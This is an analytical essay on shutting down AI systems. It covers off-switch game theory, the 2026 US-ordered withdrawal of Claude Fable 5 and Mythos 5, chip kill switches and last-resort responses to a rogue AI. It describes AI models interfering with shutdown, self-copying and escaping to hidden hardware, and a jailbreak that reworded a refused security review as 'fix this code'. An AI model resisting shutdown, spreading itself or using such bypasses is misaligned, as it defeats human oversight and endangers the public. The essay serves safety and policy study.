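A model can also restart intact, because stopping it doesn't change its saved weights. All three providers that failed on 3 September restored service within hours. Agents may lose unfinished work when they stop, and someone has to check what they had already done. Even so, a shutdown caused by a false alarm should usually be easier to reverse than in a plant.

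Restarting a computer often clears a temporary error, but restarting an AI model intact brings back any fault in its weights, including a dangerous tendency it learned in training. However, investigators can keep an exact copy of the model to study, and the provider can return to an earlier version in the meantime, which a plant operator can't do with a faulty reactor. Conitzer thinks returning to an earlier version may work if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate.

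The largest models need many specialised chips, so they run in far fewer places than ordinary software. When a computing centre in Memphis failed on 3 September, Grok stopped working for many users on the web, phones and the social network X. This concentration makes the models less reliable, but it also means that people who want to stop one have fewer buildings to shut down, unless copies are running on other machines.

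### The Off-Switch Game

An AI system that pursues a goal might try to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off, whereas a tank does nothing to keep its safety valve open. The system could do this without fearing death. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Evaluations have found AI models interfering with shutdown.

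In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their model has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is.

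Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot should therefore wait, even though it is 90 per cent sure that the action is good. If the human switches it off, that is evidence that the action was bad, so stopping serves the robot's own goal better.

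Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is perfectly rational and knows what the action is worth. Under these conditions, waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

Human error changes the result. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time. The good action then goes ahead in only 70 per cent of cases and the bad one in 30 per cent, so waiting is worth:

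0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7

This is less than the 7 from acting immediately, so the robot no longer has a reason to wait. If the human is wrong with probability ε, waiting is worth 9 − 11ε, which is less than 7 when ε is above about 18 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with the robot's confidence, for the same gain and loss.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, perfect judge | Value of waiting, judge wrong 30% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
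|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 3.1 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 5.7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent confident that its action is good has reason to wait for a human's decision only if the human's judgement is nearly perfect. If the robot were completely certain, any chance of human error would remove that reason. Not waiting is reasonable when the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But overconfidence is dangerous because it makes a system hardest to correct when it is wrong.

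In the 30 per cent example, human error lowers the expected value by 3.3, with 2.7 from stopping good actions and 0.6 from allowing bad ones. This seems to be a problem for emergency shutdown, since an owner who follows the stopping rule will mostly stop safe systems. However, the large possible losses that justify those false alarms also give the robot more reason to wait. If the bad case meant a loss of 200 instead of 20, acting at once would have an expected value of −11, compared with 0.3 for waiting, so the robot should wait even for the same unreliable judge.

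Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. Later work relaxed this assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. It advises against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

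Designers can't simply make a system as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want will propose useless actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss of value grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information about its goal. A robot that could get this information elsewhere would have less reason to leave the decision to the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third weakness of the result, alongside irrational people and overconfident machines.

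The most doubtful assumption is that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. For a system with a different goal, a person reaching for the switch is an obstacle and provides no useful information. Conitzer notes that developers can't count on a model to pursue exactly the objective they give it, since training and earlier instructions also shape what it does. The game shows that a system could be designed to accept shutdown for its own reasons, and what that design would need. It doesn't show that any existing model works this way.

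### When the AI system knows more than the human

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In an unfamiliar incident, an AI agent may have read thousands of files that the person at the switch has never seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that this gap in knowledge can remove the AI's incentive to wait for the human, even when the human is perfectly rational.

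In their example, an AI assistant has code that deletes files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and if the code isn't run, the result is worth zero.

| Operating system (only the human knows) | Result of running old-style code | Result of running new-style code |
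|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff over the four cases is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style, because old-style code can't do much harm. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

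One remedy is for the assistant to tell the human everything it has observed, since the human can then make every decision without any loss. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the assistant wait less often, because either change can create a new case in which the best joint plan is for the assistant to act alone.

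Their results describe the best plan for a single decision in which human and AI have the same interests and asking the human has no drawbacks. A designer could instead make the assistant wait every time, which would lower the average from 1.75 to 1 but ensure that the human can always use the switch. That loss of 0.75 may be too large for file deletion but acceptable for an action that could cause a catastrophe.

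### Could the shutdown come too late?

Suppose a company plans to shut a model down if tests show that it has become dangerously capable. Conitzer points out that by then the model may already be capable enough to prevent its own shutdown. In terms of the stopping rule, the share of the loss that a stop can prevent falls as the model becomes more capable, and it could reach zero just when the evidence becomes convincing.

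The simplest reply is to set the trigger lower, as engineers do with a trip point. This works only if no new model jumps from below the trigger to a dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100 on some test and the company stops at 80. If each new model scores at most 15 points more than the last, one of them has to land between 80 and 95, which warns the company in time. If a new model can gain 30 points, the company could go from 75 to 105 without warning. The margin between the trigger and the dangerous score has to be larger than the biggest jump plus the error in the test, and for an unknown threat nobody knows which test to use.

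Another reply is to build systems that let people stop them, as the Off-Switch Game recommends. Conitzer answers that people would still have to recognise when to stop a system and then do it, and that they may be tempted to keep it running because it is so useful.

His own proposal is to make shutdown the AI system's main goal. Developers would place a shutdown button behind a barrier that only a worryingly capable system could get past. A less capable system can't reach the button, so it pursues its second goal, doing useful work. A system that becomes too capable reaches the button and switches itself off, much as rising pressure opens a safety valve. Its goal of shutting down would then help the people trying to control it.

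Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which the button would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous system. Every dangerous set of abilities must have a weaker version that is already enough to reach the button. Developers must finish evaluating a system at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one. That system must press the button immediately. And people must then stop building stronger systems.

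Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong, and each could fail. Designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability, which they can't do for an unknown threat. The system might also delay, or find a harmful way to get itself switched off. Conitzer also makes a more modest case for the idea as one safeguard among several, because even if the designers overlooked one dangerous ability, the system might first develop another that opened the barrier.

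The fourth assumption depends entirely on people. A company whose model had switched itself off would have a broken product, and the quickest fix would be to strengthen the barrier and restart the model. If the company did this every time, the model would become more capable with each round until the barrier no longer gave warning. Conitzer would have the developers restart the model only after studying what happened and learning something that made them comfortable proceeding.

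## Can an AI system be stopped wherever it is running?

A developer can switch off a model only on machines the developer controls. If copies are running elsewhere, someone has to find those machines and persuade or force their owners to switch the model off. The table compares four situations, from easiest to hardest.

| Where the model runs | What someone has to locate | Who can act | What may keep running |
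|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's servers | Every service that uses the model, including internal ones | The provider | Agent programs on customers' machines |
| Several cloud providers | Every cloud that serves the model | The developer and each cloud provider | The model, on any cloud that has not acted |
| Machines of people who downloaded the weights | Every downloaded copy | Each person or firm running a copy | Almost every copy |
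| Machines nobody has identified | The hardware itself | Nobody, until investigators find it | Everything |

### One provider or several

A provider that hosts a model on its own servers can stop it without anyone else's help, but needs a complete list of where the model is in use. The same weights may serve a public website, an API, an internal coding tool and a test environment, and closing the website leaves the other three running. Even after the model stops, a customer's agent program can finish steps the model has already requested, or switch to another company's model if its owner has set up a fallback.

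Large cloud companies also sell access to other firms' models from their own data centres, so a developer may need several companies to act to stop its model. If four must act, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so within an hour, the chance that all four do is about 66 per cent. If one company is slow, anyone with an account there can keep using the model. Developers could improve the odds by naming a contact at each company in advance and including all the companies in drills.

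### Downloaded weights

A website that distributes an open-weight model can delete the file, but people who already have it can keep running it and sharing it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI warns that once developers release such a model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, tested an open-weight model from a Chinese competitor, Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

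Developers might keep some control over a model after its release by building it to run only on particular hardware, or by making it impossible to retrain for dangerous uses. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither technique had even a functional prototype, but that limiting the release of dangerous models faced no technical obstacle.

The size of the largest models gives some temporary protection. Few people own enough specialised chips to run them, and a cloud company could refuse to run a particular model. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year or less. After that, shutting down data centres no longer stops people from running equally capable models on their own computers.

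### How long a shutdown can deny a capability

Switching off a hosted model keeps its abilities from the public only until another available model matches them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of AI ability to measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. For each open-weight model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available hosted model had scored as high to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

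The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. For a shutdown, the more useful figure is the 64 days between Fable 5.1's public release and the release of Kimi's weights on 4 November. If an authority had withdrawn Fable 5.1 on the day it was released, it would have denied people that level of ability for about two months. If it had acted 30 days later, it would have done so for only 34 days. Either period would have been shorter if a competitor had offered a similar hosted model in the meantime.

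These figures hold only if the shutdown would not have slowed Kimi's development. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, so a long shutdown might also delay later open-weight models.

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier is wider for some abilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months for cyberattack skills, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gave a similar estimate in October. By December, AISI had found that on three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a hosted Anthropic model from June, which suggests that the gap has held.

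The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be more accurate. Together, these estimates suggest that withdrawing a new hosted model keeps its abilities from the public for two to ten months.

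The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders of computer systems, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattack tools by itself. By then defenders had been able to start repairing the vulnerabilities, which they could not have done if Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone.

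The gap matters when any sufficiently capable model could help people cause the harm, but much less when the danger is a fault in one model's weights, such as a tendency to deceive its users. A competitor's model may be just as capable without that fault, so shutting down the faulty model can remove the danger for good, as long as nobody has copied its weights.

### Machines nobody can identify

An AI system might copy its own weights to other computers, or a thief might steal them. Investigators would have to find the hardware before anyone could switch it off. They might trace a system through its internet address or look for hidden marks in AI-written text. Barnett and colleagues think finding the hardware could be fairly easy if the system had reached only a few data centres, but effectively impossible if it were running on home computers or a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

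Finding most of the copies may not be enough. If investigators shut down 900 of 1,000 copies and the remaining 100 double every day, there will be 1,000 again in just over three days. Investigators have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, so slowing the spread is as important as finding the machines. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at the services such a system would need, including cloud providers, online banks and freelance work websites.

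Much of this needs preparation. Barnett and colleagues rated the tools' technical readiness as high if no technological obstacle remains, medium if the tool still needs significant work, and low if nobody has a functional prototype. The table shows some of their ratings, which they describe as preliminary.

| Preparation | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the level of the data centre | High |
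| Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Protecting weights against theft | Medium |
| Monitoring or restricting use through functions built into the chips | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

The tools with high ratings work on known data centres, but those needed after a system has escaped to ordinary computers are the least developed. The ratings also leave out politics, which may be the greater obstacle, since tracking chips worldwide would require rival governments to cooperate. Barnett and colleagues want tracking to begin soon because it becomes harder as more chips reach the market. They acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but argue that controlling a dangerous system after its release would require much more intrusive measures.

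### Halting an agent from outside

The owner of a website can't switch off a stranger's AI agent, but can control what the agent reads on the site. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can make an agent abandon a harmful task. The defender has no access to the model or the servers running it. The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or harassing someone, and tried four kinds of stopping message on several models.

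With the most effective combination of message and model, 98 per cent of the agents that had not already refused the task stopped as soon as they read the message. The average rate was about 47 per cent for the most effective kind of message and 4 per cent for the least effective. Averaged over all the messages, the rate was 46 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Google's Gemma 4. When agents had instructions to ignore such messages, the rate for the most effective kind fell to 16 per cent.

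Even these rates are probably higher than they would be on the real internet, where an agent might never visit a page containing the message. The test made sure that every agent saw it. The messages also depend on agents' tendency to follow instructions in the text they read. Developers are trying to remove this weakness because it lets criminals hijack agents, but an agent that resists hijacking may also ignore a request to stop.

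The messages stopped harmless agents too. Without any message, agents running on GPT-5.2 completed 79 per cent of 250 legitimate tasks. With the message that best balanced stopping harm against sparing legitimate work, they completed 22 per cent. If agents visited a website 1,000 times a day and one visit was malicious, that message would stop the malicious agent about half the time, but it would also prevent roughly 570 legitimate tasks from being completed every day. Lee and colleagues suggest putting messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or account settings. That would disrupt fewer legitimate tasks, but they conclude that nobody has yet found a message that stops only harmful agents.

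### Shutdown functions in chips

A more forceful approach is to build the shutdown mechanism into the chips. In one design, the chip stops when it receives a command over the network, but its owner can prevent this by disconnecting it. In another, the chip stops working when its licence expires, even if it is disconnected, and starts again only when it receives a new licence signed by a regulator. The chip can check the regulator's digital signature but can't forge one.

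If chip licences last a week and regulators refuse to renew them, chips will run for another three and a half days on average. With a keep-alive signal every minute, as Nitzberg suggested, they would stop almost at once, but every chip that depends on the signalling service would also stop if the service failed for more than a minute. Neither design works on chips already in use unless their makers can add it through an update.

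In August 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea of building kill switches into chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company called such functions "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who gained control of one could disable chips that other people rely on. Nvidia's graphics chips are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres.

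Nvidia compared chip shutdown functions to the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 and which encrypted communications but let the government read them. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also rejected a comparison with the feature that disables a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

Nvidia was under pressure from the US and Chinese governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quotes a report describing a US bill that would require chips to include tracking technology and would allow for remote kill switches later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia executives the week before over possible tracking functions in its chips. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure its customers,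 but its security argument must still be addressed.

The Clipper Chip is an imperfect precedent for a shutdown function. It gave the government access to private messages, while a shutdown function can stop a chip without revealing any data. The function also need not be secret, and a law could limit it to data-centre chips so that it wouldn't affect hospital scanners. Nvidia praises software that lets it patch its customers' systems promptly. An attacker who took over that patching service might also be able to disable many chips, so some central weakness already exists.

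These replies narrow the objection but do not remove it, because a public shutdown function is still a target. The more chips it controls, the more an attacker gains by taking control of it. Schneier made the same objection to an internet kill switch.

Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how often someone would misuse the switch. For example, if a national switch for AI chips would prevent $200 billion of damage in an emergency that occurs once in 200 years, its average benefit is $1 billion a year. If each malicious shutdown costs $20 billion, the switch does more harm than good when they happen more than once in 20 years. Dividing the switch into ten regional ones would cut the damage from one stolen key to about $2 billion, although attackers would then have ten keys to steal.

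Regulators could also require three of five key holders to approve a shutdown. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any one key, the chance of getting at least three is only about one in 860. The arrangement can also make a genuine shutdown more dependable. If each holder has an 80 per cent chance of answering an emergency call in time, at least three of the five will answer 94 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each theft and each holder's response is independent of the others. Five keys on the same make of device may share a flaw, and one government may be able to pressure all five holders.

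Blackmail is harder to prevent than theft. Criminals who captured the switch could demand money just by threatening to use it, and even a false claim to have captured it might frighten the owners into paying. A government with a switch for chips it had exported could threaten the countries that bought them. Those countries might then buy chips elsewhere, so the switch would work on fewer of the world's machines.

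Shutdown procedures at each data centre avoid much of this danger, because attackers would have to reach many separate sites to cause the same damage. The technology is also ready. But these procedures depend on staff at every site cooperating, so they would be slower than a central switch and would not work against a hidden data centre.

### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

If an AI system had already spread around the world, governments might consider much more destructive measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed an extreme case in which the system threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain it.

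One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces voltages in electronic equipment on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could produce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

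The pulses would probably do great damage to power grids, which people depend on as much as the AI system does. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would be better wherever people know which machines to target.

Another option is to shut down the global internet, to keep the system from copying itself and to stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

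- The large networks that carry most international traffic could withdraw the information that tells other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of almost all these networks at once, and many are foreign.
- Governments could disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But local copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
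- Workers could physically disconnect the cables and exchanges. The world has more than 1,000 exchanges, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. Disconnecting the most important ones would disrupt most traffic, but some would find another route.

Any of these measures would also disrupt banks, emergency services, industrial control systems and the armed forces. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

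The remaining option is to fight the system with other AI programs. Some could spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Others could search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these programs would be more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to infrastructure. But nobody has built them, and people might lose control of them too. A built-in shutdown function would let people remove the programs after the crisis, but the rogue system might discover it and use it to shut them down.

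Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI system that has spread worldwide, so preventing the spread is far more important. He deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting the power to particular data centres, so his conclusion isn't evidence against those. He also thinks countries would have more options if they had agreed on a joint response before the crisis.

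Officials might also lose time working out what they are facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack, participants advising an imaginary US president favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. RAND told them about a week into the scenario that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. If the number of copies doubled every day, it would be 128 times as large after a week.

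## What happened when AI systems were shut down?

Two AI shutdowns in the summer of 2026 involved hosted models, which are the easiest kind to stop. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer after a US government order. In July, OpenAI stopped models that had broken into Hugging Face during a test. In both cases, the hard part was deciding whether the evidence justified a shutdown.

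### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the public, and separate AI programs called classifiers blocked requests that might help someone break into computers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in software.

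Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

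The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 13:00, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

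At 17:21 Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. They were offline by about 22:00, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept running.

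### The disputed evidence

Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, publicly argued instead that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

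Officials already distrusted the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and was fighting the government in court over the blacklisting that followed. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the government had earlier approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The bypass may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

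Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. An opinion piece published by the think tank CEPA (2026) gave more detail. The researchers had given Fable code with known and deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Fable found some vulnerabilities this way, and in one case it also wrote a demonstration of how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

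Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, at least eight besides Fable, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* (2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities.

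Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it consulted. But other companies could easily repeat the tests, and Amazon, which knew the technique best, worked with Anthropic on the review. The bypass probably gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

It is harder to say whether the bypass was a sign of something worse. Security researchers distinguish a narrow bypass, which unlocks one behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours. The best public evidence for the government's side is a report in The Stack that, a few days before the order, the head of red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) at the UK's AISI had described "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal bypass by 30 June, and that the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both Anthropic's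 old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The two sides were therefore arguing about different dangers. If the danger was the reported technique, withdrawing Fable prevented almost no harm, because attackers could use another model. Under the stopping rule, no level of certainty would then have justified withdrawing it. But if the danger was a future universal bypass of the most capable hacking model available, a shutdown might have prevented a great deal of harm, and modest evidence could have been enough to justify it.

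Anthropic also objected to the government's apparent standard for a shutdown, which was that someone had found a bypass. The company suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such techniques. If so, every model on the market would meet that standard, and Anthropic said that applying it across the industry would stop all new releases. A usable standard would have to specify how much a bypass must unlock to justify a shutdown.

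### An export control on a service

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice that requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that precedes a new rule. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

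Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

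More fundamentally, using a hosted model may not be an export at all. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. The export-control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

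The government could reply that access to a model eventually gives away its abilities through distillation, the training of rival models on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. An expert can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

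The choice of law also explains why the order treated users differently by nationality. Christakis could find no other law that would have let the government withdraw a model from Americans immediately. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone, since that was their first request, and used the strongest legal power available. Nationality was a poor indicator of danger, since the order would have cut off a French hospital's security team but let an American criminal keep using Fable.

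### How the models came back

By 16 June, talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos again. Fable stayed barred, and he reserved the right to change his mind. He wrote of "significant progress" and of Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on release standards, but did not explain what had changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

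Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. This order makes sense if the purpose was to control who used the models, because the government had a list of Mythos users and could not have had one for Fable. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, and the large cloud companies were to restore it later. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had been about Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

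The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding and debugging, so some disruption continued after the models returned.

The broad shutdown ended with a narrow classifier, which Anthropic could have run throughout if it had been ready. Nobody could have trained and tested such a classifier in the 90 minutes the company says it had. Anthropic could perhaps have sent every coding request to an older model in the meantime, but by the evening that would not have satisfied an order that covered all foreign use.

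Work on common criteria began only after the shutdown, as it had with the volcanic ash limits of 2010. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google started drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale would consider how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it.

A plain average of the scores would overrate Amazon's finding. According to Anthropic, the bypass offered nothing beyond existing tools and worked only narrowly, which makes it minor. But it was a short, simple request, so it would score high on ease of use and ease of discovery. Ease of use should count only to the extent that a bypass gives an attacker something new.

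### What customers and defenders lost

Published accounts of the damage are mostly predictions and complaints. In *Total Recall*, the market research firm Forrester considered a substantial effect on businesses unlikely because the models were so new that most companies had not yet built them into their products.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, disagreed. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, and it sued the government on 23 June, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A plaintiff has an incentive to describe its losses in strong terms, but the case shows how an order about foreigners can disrupt an American firm.

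The strongest objections came from people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 16 June that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the order. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster warned that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that the order would shorten it. Defenders' lead may last only a few months, and eighteen days is a large part of that. However, neither article gives the number of flaws that defenders would have repaired in those eighteen days.

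The order also interrupted safety work. The Next Web reported that AISI had been testing the two models when it lost access to them. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A shutdown order could avoid this by exempting the people investigating the danger, as Lutnick's letter of 26 June partly did.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If it collects this information, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only some users. Collecting it would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy, and the narrower shutdown would be no better aimed at dangerous users.

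### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

Economists measured the effects of an earlier shutdown. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary ban on OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The regulator was concerned about privacy, including a recent data leak and the lack of age checks. On 12 April it set out the changes OpenAI had to make before ChatGPT could return, whereas Lutnick never published any such conditions for Fable. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April.

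Because the ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could compare programmers there with others in Europe. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) tracks the output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

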